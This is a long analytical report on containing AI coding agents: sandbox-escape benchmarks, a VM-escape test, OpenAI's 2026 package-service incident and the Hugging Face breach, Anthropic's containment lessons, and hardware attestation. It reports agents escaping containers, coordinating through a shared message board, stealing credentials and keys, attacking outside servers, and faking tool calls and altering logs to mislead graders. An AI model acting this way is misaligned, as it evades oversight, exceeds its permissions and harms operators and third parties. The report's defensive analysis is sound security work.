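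A check can also fail because of timing. If the agent sends two refund requests at the same moment, both may pass the check for earlier refunds before the payment records show either. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sees the same pattern in a flaw, since patched by Anthropic, that let Claude Code run a project's code before the user had answered whether they trusted the project.

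Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of the layer where agents act. Every enforcement mechanism in them depends on the honesty of whoever writes the policy, and none deals with mistakes in writing it. One of the surveyed systems, the Open Agent Passport, cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy. That result assumes nobody had compromised the enforcement software.

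Rules written in ordinary practice are much less reliable. Another surveyed project, ShellSieve, tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. These lists permit whatever they don't mention, an arrangement Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. Lists of permitted commands can also fail if they match a command's text, since the same text can have different effects. Willison considers them inherently unreliable and prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do.

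Blocking a command can also be unsafe. In tests by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, reported by Willison, Claude Code's automatic approval system let a harmful process start. In a few runs, Claude noticed the process and tried to stop it, but the approval system blocked its command.

### A system that states its base

*Kairos*, published in October 2026, avoids judging commands by their text. It runs the agent in a microVM and puts its monitor on the host, where it sees only effects, such as a change to a file or a request to a website. A script that the agent has written and a built-in tool look the same from there. *Kairos* makes three guarantees:

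- Every effect on the outside passes through the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible until the monitor has released it.
- Nobody outside can ever observe an effect that the monitor has refused.

These hold even if the agent is entirely hostile, as long as the isolation layer, the monitor and the host work correctly and no other channel leads out. Escapes from the isolation layer, covert channels, attacks on availability and harm from the agent's written replies are out of scope.

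The guarantees don't depend on the monitor making good decisions, which *Kairos* treats as a separate problem. The policy first refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids. It then releases an effect if the values that control it, such as a web address or a command, came from sources the operator has declared trusted, and if the data it carries is cleared for the destination. All other effects wait while the agent carries on with a provisional copy of the files. A "decision oracle", which is a language model by default but may be a person, later releases or discards them, but it can't overturn a refusal.

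Waiting helps because an early step in an attack can look harmless. In the paper's example, a web page leads the agent to add a script to a software project. The policy can't determine whether the script is legitimate, so it defers the change. When the script runs and tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the attempt, which gives the oracle good reason to discard the script as well. The oracle has to decide immediately on requests whose results the agent needs right away, such as fetching a page.

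*Kairos* reduced the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of attacks through planted instructions. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, about as many as it did without protection. When the monitor refused everything the policy couldn't approve, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. Against an attacker that rewrote its instructions after each failure, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without protection.

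These figures measure the decisions, not the guarantees. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, and an adapter passed the simulated actions to the monitor, so there was no microVM boundary to test. The agents were also misled rather than hostile. *Kairos* tracks data by matching text at the boundary, which fails if the agent deliberately disguises what it sends. *Kairos* acknowledges that only the three guarantees hold against such an agent.

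The trusted computing base that *Kairos* lists is the complete one for a policy that nothing leaves without passing the monitor. For a policy that no secret leaves, the base also includes the operator's rules, the sources the operator has declared trusted and the oracle. In effect it includes the agent too, because the protection assumes that the agent won't disguise the secret.

### Testing containers with planted weaknesses

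*Kairos* assumes that its isolation layer holds. In March 2026 Marchand and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, released SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well language models break out of containers. Each task runs a container inside a virtual machine, and the model succeeds if it reads a secret file stored on the virtual machine outside the container. A model that succeeds is still inside the virtual machine. The testers planted a known weakness in each of the 18 tasks. Four are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the container tool or its settings, and six are in the kernel. The testers told the model to escape but did not tell it which weakness was there.

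With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Many runs cost about a dollar. The larger models were good at exploiting common misconfigurations. Marchand and colleagues sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels by how long a security professional would need to solve them, and no model solved any task in the two hardest levels.

This changed within about two months. The team tested newer models with a budget of 100 million tokens, forty times the earlier one, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once on every task. The larger budget means the improvement may not come from the models alone. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the model's own attempts had broken the sandbox, which stopped responding. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure to escape because in real use it would attract attention and stop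 the agent. That holds if the monitor runs outside the virtual machine, but in some runs the whole virtual machine went down, which would have taken down any monitor running on it.

SandboxEscapeBench deliberately weakens its targets, so it measures only how often models find and exploit a weakness that is present. To estimate the chance that an agent escapes through a known weakness, an operator has to multiply that rate by the chance that the host has the weakness. If, hypothetically, one host in twenty had it, a model that exploits it half the time would escape from 2.5% of hosts, and a model that always exploits it would escape from 5%. Beyond that point, better models can't raise this part of the risk, which then depends only on how well people maintain the hosts. The tests also had no one watching for intruders. They exclude flaws that nobody has discovered yet, so even a model that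 failed every task might escape from a well-maintained container.

The benchmark's history suggests that weaknesses are often present. During development, models found four ways out that the testers had not planted, two of which relied on default login details left in the virtual machine. The testers were specialists building a test for this kind of failure, yet they closed the gaps only after models had used them.

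Marchand and colleagues recommend configuring containers carefully to avoid common mistakes and quickly patching known flaws in the kernel and container tools. They also advise developers not to rely on Docker alone. This agrees with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

### A virtual machine on a developer's computer

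In August 2026, Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, tested that bare minimum without planting anything. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes how he told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from the kind of virtual machine he would normally use to contain an agent. The virtual machine ran on QEMU and KVM on his own Linux computer. He counts three escapes and updated the system after each of the first two.

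About an hour into the test, the agent tried to use a kernel flaw made public a few weeks earlier. The attempt froze the computer, so it was not strictly an escape, but Dinaburg has no doubt that a revised version would have worked. He then installed the latest kernel from his Linux distribution. This time the agent escaped through a networking library that Dinaburg had not known he was running. The library's developers had fixed the flaws the agent used, but the distribution's version still contained them. Finally, he built the newest QEMU and its libraries from source, with only the features he needed. Over about twelve hours, the agent found three unreported flaws, combined them with a fourth that his kernel still lacked a fix for, and escaped again.

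This is much better evidence about maintained systems than a planted weakness would be, but it comes from one computer. Dinaburg used an older release of his distribution and had turned off the kernel's protections against certain processor flaws, although the agent could not exploit those flaws reliably. He started the agent outside the virtual machine, with a connection into it, and restarted the computer by hand whenever it froze. A cloud company's hosts would have a smaller device model and faster updates, and someone might notice the crashes.

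Each repair removed a real route, and the agent needed more time and less familiar flaws to find the next one. Operators can install available updates, but it is much harder to notice that a distribution is missing a fix, particularly one that the developers never labelled as a security fix. Nobody can install a fix for an unknown flaw, but operators can remove the software that contains it. Dinaburg blames the size of the attack surface, meaning all the code that hostile input can reach, and notes that even giving the virtual machine a display adds to it. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Schneier (2026) repeated this conclusion and said that the approach "won't work".

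### Whether sandboxing is enough

According to Sabin's *Forget the sandbox* (2026), the security industry was looking beyond traditional sandboxes by October 2026. Two weeks earlier, the cryptographer Matthew Green had set out to assess the debate in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He begins with the year's incidents, including the failure of OpenAI's package service.

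Green also describes a danger that requires no flaw in any sandbox. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that the agents at OpenAI left instructions for one another in the service's shared package store, and that these changed what the recipients did. If people's personal agents did the same through email, Slack or shared documents, a message could take over an agent that then passes it on, which is all a computer worm needs. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will spread such messages, although Green knows of no case outside tests.

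The strongest reply to the pessimists is that an imperfect boundary can still be worth having. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment, though vulnerabilities remained, and concludes that operators need virtual machines with a minimal attack surface and rapid patching. Dinaburg's results support this reply more than his title suggests, because an escape that takes twelve hours and repeatedly freezes the host gives a watchful operator far more chance to intervene than one that takes an hour. Green also describes how OpenAI rebuilt the machine that ran its package service without patching a known, weeks-old kernel flaw. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, thinks that an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped as OpenAI's agents did, and that people were surprised only because they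 had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder.

Making escapes less likely may not be enough. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and observes that the potential damage grows as agents become more capable. If escapes happen half as often but each does three times the harm, total harm still rises. A hostile agent can also keep trying, so halving the number of exploitable flaws helps an operator little if nobody notices the failed attempts.

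The reply is persuasive about agents that break through a boundary, but it doesn't answer Green's point about agents that influence one another through services they are allowed to use. Patching the package store would not have stopped an agent from leaving a message there if the store's rules permitted writing. Keeping agents from reading what other agents have written is feasible for software packages but much harder for email and shared documents, where people want agents to read what others write and reply.

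## Which trusted parts failed in the incidents of 2026

The shared package store that worries Green belonged to OpenAI. In July 2026, agents escaped through it and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI's August technical report shows which trusted parts failed, in what order, and who noticed.

### The package service and its shared credential

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. To measure the most the models could do, it had turned off the filters that block such work in its public products. The agents' containers had no direct internet connection, but many tasks involve installing software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's commercial package service, inside its research network. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet when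 agents requested them.

Two policies depended on this service. It had to keep the agents offline by fetching packages and nothing else, and keep agents on separate tasks apart by preventing one from reading what another had written. It was poorly suited to the second job. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) note in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the product isn't explicitly designed to hide users' activity from one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI let them examine its records of the incident.

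OpenAI had also given many workloads the same credential for the service, so the credential couldn't show which agent had made a request.

### The signals from May to July

The agents first misused the package service through access OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the service asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the service as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.

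On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used another flaw and the shared credential to become administrators of the package service. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. The staff who investigated traced the scanning to ExploitGym. They also saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

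It ran until 4 July, when the agents' traffic overloaded the service and took it down. While restoring it, responders found an administrator account that no person had created. OpenAI rebuilt the service, stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads and told JFrog about the flaw. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. One team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had described it in June, but nobody with the authority to stop the runs had put this information together.

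The rebuilt service kept the agents offline for less than two days. They reached the internet again early on 8 July, and by that evening they had a new message board. On 9 July, one agent broke out of its container into the virtual machine around it and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service, a route that OpenAI had opened and the controls didn't cover.

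Over the next few days, agents found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also gained administrator-level access to a cluster (a group of machines managed as one) and copied four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board in this period and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

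None of this began as an attempt to escape. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents that couldn't solve a task in the intended way looked for other ways, and some had the budget to keep looking for days. A platform that fails against such agents would presumably do no better against one that was hostile from the start.

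Along the way, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online without a login. Modal says its platform and the isolation between its customers were not compromised. The failure was in the customer's setup, where Lampson expected most failures.

### The kernel and the cluster's identity system

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI learned of its role after the agents had attacked its own platform.

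At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests to the identity system from the package service's accounts. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's central store. At 15:59 they took control of the machine that hosted the package service, and they went on to gain administrator rights over the whole cluster. The monitoring tool had worked, but responders only began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert. The agents did much of the damage in between.

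Agents managed to run code inside the package service, then took over its host, a machine in the cluster, through a kernel flaw that was already public. The kernel was the one beneath the service, not beneath the agents' own sandboxes, and only a container separated the service from the host. By contrast, the agent that broke out of its container on 9 July was still inside a virtual machine. OpenAI had put a stronger boundary around some of its agents than around the service they all depended on.

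Patching the kernel might not have protected the secrets. According to OpenAI's timeline, the secrets were read over an hour before the host was taken over, although the report's main text describes the takeover first.

From what OpenAI has described, the identity system worked as designed. It accepts anyone who presents valid credentials, and the agents had taken valid credentials from machines they controlled. They used these to create new entry points from the public internet into OpenAI's cloud network, which may have exposed part of the research platform to outsiders. The network boundary therefore did not meet Anderson's requirement that it be tamper-proof.

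The events of 19 July share a cause with the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI treats them as separate because they contributed nothing to the attack. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package service uses to sign its administrators' credentials, and left a copy in a part of the service that anyone on the network could read. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the copy and used it to make themselves administrators. The key still worked because OpenAI didn't know it had been stolen and so hadn't replaced it.

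| Trusted part | How it failed | What followed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package service | Passed agents' requests to the internet and stored their messages | Agents went online and worked together | A team's observation in May, an alert in June, an outage in July |
| Shared credential | Gave many agents the same access | Agents could leave messages without exploiting a flaw, and were one step closer to administrator rights | The inquiry into the outage |
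| Service's signing key | Remained valid after agents stole it | A second model's agents became administrators | The inquiry after 19 July |
| Host kernel | Lacked the fix for a public flaw | Agents took over the package service's host | The inquiry after 19 July |
| Identity system | Accepted valid credentials from agents that had stolen them | Agents controlled the cluster and could change its network | The alert on 19 July |
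| On-call staff | Decided in June that the evaluation could continue | Agents kept control of the package service for another week | OpenAI's later review |

### Controls that were not independent

OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping but independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks. It also advises assuming that models will attack the controls.

The incident supports this, though the word "independent" covers two problems. One is common-cause failure, which happened on 19 July. Administrator rights gave the agents control of the machines, the network boundary and the secrets at once, and the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. The same stolen access could have undermined both prevention and detection.

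The escape to the internet on 9 July was a different kind of failure. It went through the package service, which the network controls were configured to allow. The container failed, but those controls did not, and OpenAI reports no escape from the virtual machine. More firewalls of the same kind would not have changed the outcome, because each would have had the same exception. Safeguards back each other up only against routes that they all block, and on this route the package service was effectively the only safeguard.

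Detection had a similar gap. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of many of its agents, but did not run them on these evaluations. The remaining security tools were more general and could detect a network scan or an odd request, but not what the agents were planning.

### OpenAI's redesign

On 20 July OpenAI cut the research environment's access to the package service, and it later removed the service from that environment. It also required every workload there to run in a microVM and, at first, blocked all outgoing traffic. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the permanent design follows the principle that compromising one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

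The technical report sets out the main changes:

- High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which make escape harder but not impossible, as The Stack reports.
- Two separate layers restrict the network, one at the sandbox and the other in the infrastructure of the cluster. Further controls are meant to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own boundaries.
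- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing every shared service that high-risk workloads can still reach.
- More sensors watch the hosts, the network and the identity system, along with decoys that raise an alarm if anything touches them.

The change to shared services matters most for preventing failures like those in July. Better sandboxes would not have blocked the route through the package service, and a second network layer helps only if it has no exception for that service. The second layer's value also depends on whether one administrator account controls both layers, a detail missing from the August report.

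The redesign failed at first. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The same document describes a central system for halting jobs. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a stricter approach, in which models train and take tests in an offline imitation of the outside world.

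Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that a cached copy of the web has replaced the live one. OpenAI's research environment already had a web cache in May, but that cache could pass requests on to live sites, and agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. The August plan still allowed live fetching in some cases. A store of saved pages that never contacts the outside has no connection for an agent to misuse, so the policy no longer depends on a proxy telling good requests from bad ones. Agents could still pass messages to each other through the store if they can write to it.

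OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new environment. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Agents had got around the same restrictions in July, but this time OpenAI had told them to try. Deliberate testing is a much better way to find such holes, and OpenAI has resumed training with stronger defences. But because the tests found every kind of hole they looked for, they are weak evidence that none are left. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* accordingly treats a rigorous, evidence-based argument for safety as something to work towards.

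### How far the logs could be relied on

Investigators could reconstruct the incident only from records, and OpenAI reports that many of the agents tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs. They did so because they wrongly expected the program scoring ExploitGym to read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

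The review by Wijk and colleagues is the best available check on this statement. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. At least 96 of the transcripts, just over 7%, contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appears to run one command and receive its result when something else had happened. In one example, an agent appears to run a command that prints a certain word, but the recorded output is a different word that the agent had chosen in advance.

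This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement if OpenAI meant that the logs were accurate, but easier if it meant that no agent altered a log after the event or hid its actions completely. The transcripts also contain the agents' reasoning and the steps they took to prepare each fake, so someone who reads a whole transcript can discover the deception, but a monitor that looks only at commands and results could be fooled. Wijk and colleagues did not address OpenAI's wording because the two reports came out on the same day and they had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

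A log can be unreliable because its entries were false when written, somebody changed them later, or some are missing. The entries for the faked calls were false when written. The system stored what it received, but the agents had taken control of the part of the sandbox that ran commands and reported the results. The log in *Right to History* would have preserved these false entries. The remedy is to observe actions from somewhere the agent can't reach, as *Kairos* does from the host.

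More reassuringly, Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in the real transcripts, although they can't rule it out. Agents could edit copies of the logs inside their own containers, but OpenAI recorded the real transcripts elsewhere, and many agents realised this.

Some transcripts lost recent activity when containers reset, and others seem to end early. To measure the gaps, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched for the actions that had produced them. They found the exact action for 93 and the likely author of nearly all the rest. They estimate that the transcripts capture a little over 90% of the agents' activity there. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the reviewers had to reconstruct them.

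The review has several limits that make these numbers less reassuring. Every fake that the reviewers found was a small and obvious test. A subtle one would be much harder to find, and their first search for deception had missed the faked calls. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, which made that model part of the review's trusted computing base. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the reviewers say they can't rule out that it misled them.

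The review's most serious limit is that it stops at 13 July. No outsider has therefore published a check of the logs for 19 July, when the agents controlled a cluster and had read the credentials of the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI's report does not describe any use of those credentials. OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but the only account of that validation is OpenAI's own.

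Records kept by another party are better evidence. Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 events, which it analysed with a model running on its own machines. When OpenAI contacted it on 20 July about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response and had seen the address of OpenAI's package service in its investigation. The agents had gained wide access at Hugging Face too, so its log may not be fully reliable. But to hide the connection, they would have had to falsify both companies' records consistently.

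### What held and what failed at Anthropic

In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that the hypervisors, gVisor and the kernel's system call filter had proved dependable in containing Claude, but that a network proxy it had written itself had failed. According to Anthropic, this was because the standard tools had faced determined attackers for years, whereas its own code was new.

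The failure occurred in Claude Cowork, which works on a user's files inside a virtual machine. The proxy let the machine contact Anthropic's service because the product can't run without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The sandbox worked as Anthropic had designed it, and the proxy let the files through because their destination was on the approved list.

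Anthropic now treats adding a site to such a list as granting every function the site offers. The same lesson would have applied to OpenAI's package service, which could do far more than fetch packages. That service's failure also suggests a correction to Anthropic's rule that the weakest layer is the one you built yourself, because the service was a commercial product with many users and still failed badly. It held the same position as Anthropic's proxy, since each was the part that let permitted traffic through a boundary that otherwise held.

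Anthropic's fix was a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the credential issued to that session. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. It should work well against an agent that somebody has misled, but an agent that took full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with it. Anthropic says only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive such a takeover, and it relies on those two for most of the protection.

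Isolation also made detection harder. Many companies install endpoint security software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. This software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so customers' security teams couldn't see what the agent was doing there. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Isolating an agent may therefore require a separate observer inside the boundary, which then needs protection from the agent.

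People were a weak safeguard too. Claude Code originally asked users before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, and they approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless or how many harmful requests they approved. Anthropic also reported that users paid less attention as the requests piled up, which is better evidence that their approval was a weak safeguard. In response, it added a sandbox in which Claude needs no permission for most actions, which cut requests by 84%.

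Approval can fail even when the user is paying attention, as an internal Anthropic exercise showed in February 2026. A researcher persuaded a colleague to give Claude instructions that looked routine but included sending the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the user had typed the request, there was little to make the model refuse or to trigger a monitor that looks for departures from the user's wishes. Anthropic concludes that only limits on which files and addresses Claude can reach would have stopped the transfer.

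In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like OpenAI, it removed the connection instead of relying on supervision.

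Other organisations' platforms have also failed. OpenAI says a misconfigured test environment at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, let models reach the public internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing.

### What a company's own report can establish

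Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies whose platforms failed. Their reports are most convincing where they give specific, embarrassing details. OpenAI had little to gain from revealing that its staff had looked into the agents' behaviour in June and let the evaluation continue, or that a stolen key still worked six days later. Hugging Face and JFrog could also have contradicted OpenAI on several points, because Hugging Face knew what had happened on its own servers and JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws in JFrog's product.

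The reports are much weaker evidence of what did not happen. OpenAI says it found no evidence that any workload ran a tampered file that agents had planted in the package service. How useful that finding is depends on the logs and on whether anyone looked in the right place.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence of how the monitors would do against something new, because OpenAI had studied this same incident to improve their ability to spot this kind of behaviour. And an earlier alert would have prevented the breach only if the people alerted had stopped the runs, which the on-call staff did not do in June.

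Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models had hacked four services besides Hugging Face. The technical report, published eight days later, says that agents attacked one other service and used exposed credentials to get into some others. The two accounts may differ on whether using exposed credentials counts as hacking.

Outside reviewers help, but the company largely decides what they can find. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise went or how OpenAI handled its investigation. OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removals that were important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also say they worried about discouraging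 companies from inviting reviewers in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

The reviewers' findings depended heavily on the access OpenAI gave them. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. After the reviewers said so in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back and gave them about 1,200 more, some of which they already had. During this last visit, they learned that agents had successfully faked tool calls. If the review had ended after the two days originally planned, readers would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the logs.

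Such reports, however many there are, can't supply the failure rates needed for the calculations in the earlier illustrations. They cover only platforms where somebody noticed a failure, so they don't show how many platforms contained their agents or how many failures went unnoticed. For example, OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet since May, and the public learned of it only because some of them later broke into another company.

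## Hardware attestation and the prototypes that use it

Readers of a company's incident report must trust the company about which software its machines were running. Remote attestation can replace part of that trust with a signature over the code that starts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The machine's operator shouldn't be able to obtain the signing key. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds a complete virtual machine.

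### From measurement to released key

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how hardware attestation works on AMD's server processors. All three authors work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. Intel's and Arm's versions differ in detail but follow the same scheme.

Suppose an organisation wants to run a monitor on a rented machine. The monitor needs a secret key to decrypt the agents' logs, and the organisation will release that key only if the machine has started the right software.

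1. While the cloud company's software loads the virtual machine, a small security processor on the chip measures it, which means computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes.
2. The monitor generates a pair of keys and asks the security processor for a report. With the request it sends a hash of its public key and of a random number that the organisation has just chosen.
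3. The security processor puts the measurement, the firmware version and the monitor's hash into a report. It signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fixed in the chip during manufacture.
4. The organisation's verifier, a program on a machine it already trusts, fetches certificates from AMD. It checks that they link AMD's root key to this chip's key, and that the chip's key signed the report.
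5. The verifier compares the measurement with the value it expects. It also checks that the hash is right, that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off.
6. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts the secret key so that only the monitor can read it, and sends it.

The measurement covers the contents of memory pages and the order in which they load. After each page, the security processor computes dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, H(pᵢ), mᵢ), where H is the hash function, pᵢ is the page's contents, and mᵢ contains its address, type and permissions. Because each value depends on the one before, a change to any measured page changes the final result.

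The random number stops an operator from reusing an old report, and the public key stops them from presenting a genuine report and then collecting the secret on a different machine. The verifier also needs its own copy of AMD's root key, because someone who controls the network could otherwise supply a fake key and matching certificates.

In this procedure the wrong software can start, but it won't receive the secret. The owner can prevent it from starting at all by signing the expected measurement beforehand, so that the security processor refuses to launch anything else.

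### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report proves that a genuine AMD chip with particular firmware started particular code, but not that the code is sound. If the monitor has a hidden flaw, the chip will still measure it correctly and the verifier will accept it.

The measurement usually covers the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, startup files and initial processor state. It leaves out disks mounted later and downloaded code. Designers can extend the check, for example by having the measured kernel verify each block it reads from disk. But an agent that keeps installing packages and writing scripts will soon be running mostly unmeasured code. Attestation therefore suits the safeguards around an agent, which should be small and seldom change, much better than the agent's workspace.

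A valid report also doesn't show that the code is still uncompromised. If an attacker takes over the monitor an hour after it starts, the earlier report remains valid. Requesting a new report doesn't help much, because its measurement still describes the code as it was at launch.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "attestation" for a technique aimed at this gap. A program on each machine in a cluster monitors the agents and regularly sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which checks it against what each agent is allowed to do. The system detected all four kinds of attack that the team built, usually in under a second. However, the signature comes from ordinary software on a machine that the agent also uses. An agent that took over that machine's kernel could presumably make the program sign false evidence. The team assumes that the attacker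 starts without administrator rights.

Somebody also has to choose the expected measurement. An organisation can compute it from source code, but only if building the software twice gives the same bytes. Otherwise it has to accept the value from whoever built the software, perhaps with a public log to show that other customers received the same one. When a provider writes closed software and also publishes its expected measurement, a valid report shows only that the provider is running the software it intended to run.

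### Who has to be trusted instead

A confidential virtual machine removes the cloud company's software and remote administrators from the trusted computing base, so customers depend much more on the chip maker. They have to trust that AMD put no backdoor in the chip, protects its root keys, issues authentic certificates and writes security firmware without exploitable flaws. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

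This is usually a good exchange for a single safeguard, because fewer people and much less code can break it. But it creates a new common cause of failure when applied to many safeguards. If an organisation moves its monitor, log writer and policy engine to separate confidential virtual machines, a flaw in the chip maker's firmware may expose all three, even though a flaw in one host's hypervisor no longer does.

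The cloud company remains partly in the trusted computing base because it has physical possession of the machines, and AMD's design depends on whoever has possession not tampering with them while they run. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that this is normally the same company whose hypervisor the design treats as hostile. Trusting the company with the hardware but not the hypervisor makes sense if the threat is a remote intruder or an agent that has taken over the hypervisor, since neither can physically touch the hardware, but much less sense if the threat is the company itself or a technician in its data centre.

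Because a TEE hides the agent's memory from the host, it also makes outside monitoring harder, as Cowork's virtual machine does.

### Protecting the model on a GPU

A confidential virtual machine protects the memory of the main processor, but large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory a hostile host could otherwise read. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode to prevent this. Before using the GPU, the virtual machine checks a separate attestation report on the GPU's identity, firmware and mode. The two then set up an encrypted channel, and the GPU rejects requests that arrive from the host by any other route. Relying on this mode adds Nvidia to the trusted computing base.

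Confidential mode appears to reduce performance only slightly. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) reports that, for a small open model on an H100 GPU, it cut throughput by less than 3% and raised the delay before the first piece of output from about 23 to 31 milliseconds.

AI companies have their own reasons to want such protection. In June 2025 Anthropic published the technical report *Confidential inference via trusted virtual machines*. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) cites it among work that uses TEEs to keep customers' inputs and the models' weights secret. Attestation could also help a customer check that the inference server runs the intended model, but a customer who can't examine the weights would learn only that they match a fingerprint from the developer.

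### Three prototypes

Researchers have built attestation into agent systems to defend against three different adversaries. Omega, by Bodea and colleagues, protects agents from a hostile cloud operator. Proof-of-Guardrail, by Jin and colleagues, protects users from a developer who falsely claims to run a safety filter. Airlock, which Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) designed after the July incident at OpenAI, protects the safeguards from the agent.

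| | Omega | Proof-of-Guardrail | Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed hostile | Cloud operator's software, other agents | The agent's developer | The agent, its kernel and the host's software |
| Trusted | AMD and Nvidia hardware, Omega's own runtime | Amazon's hypervisor, the program around the filter, outside model services | Arm-based hardware, its firmware, the supervisor's virtual machine |
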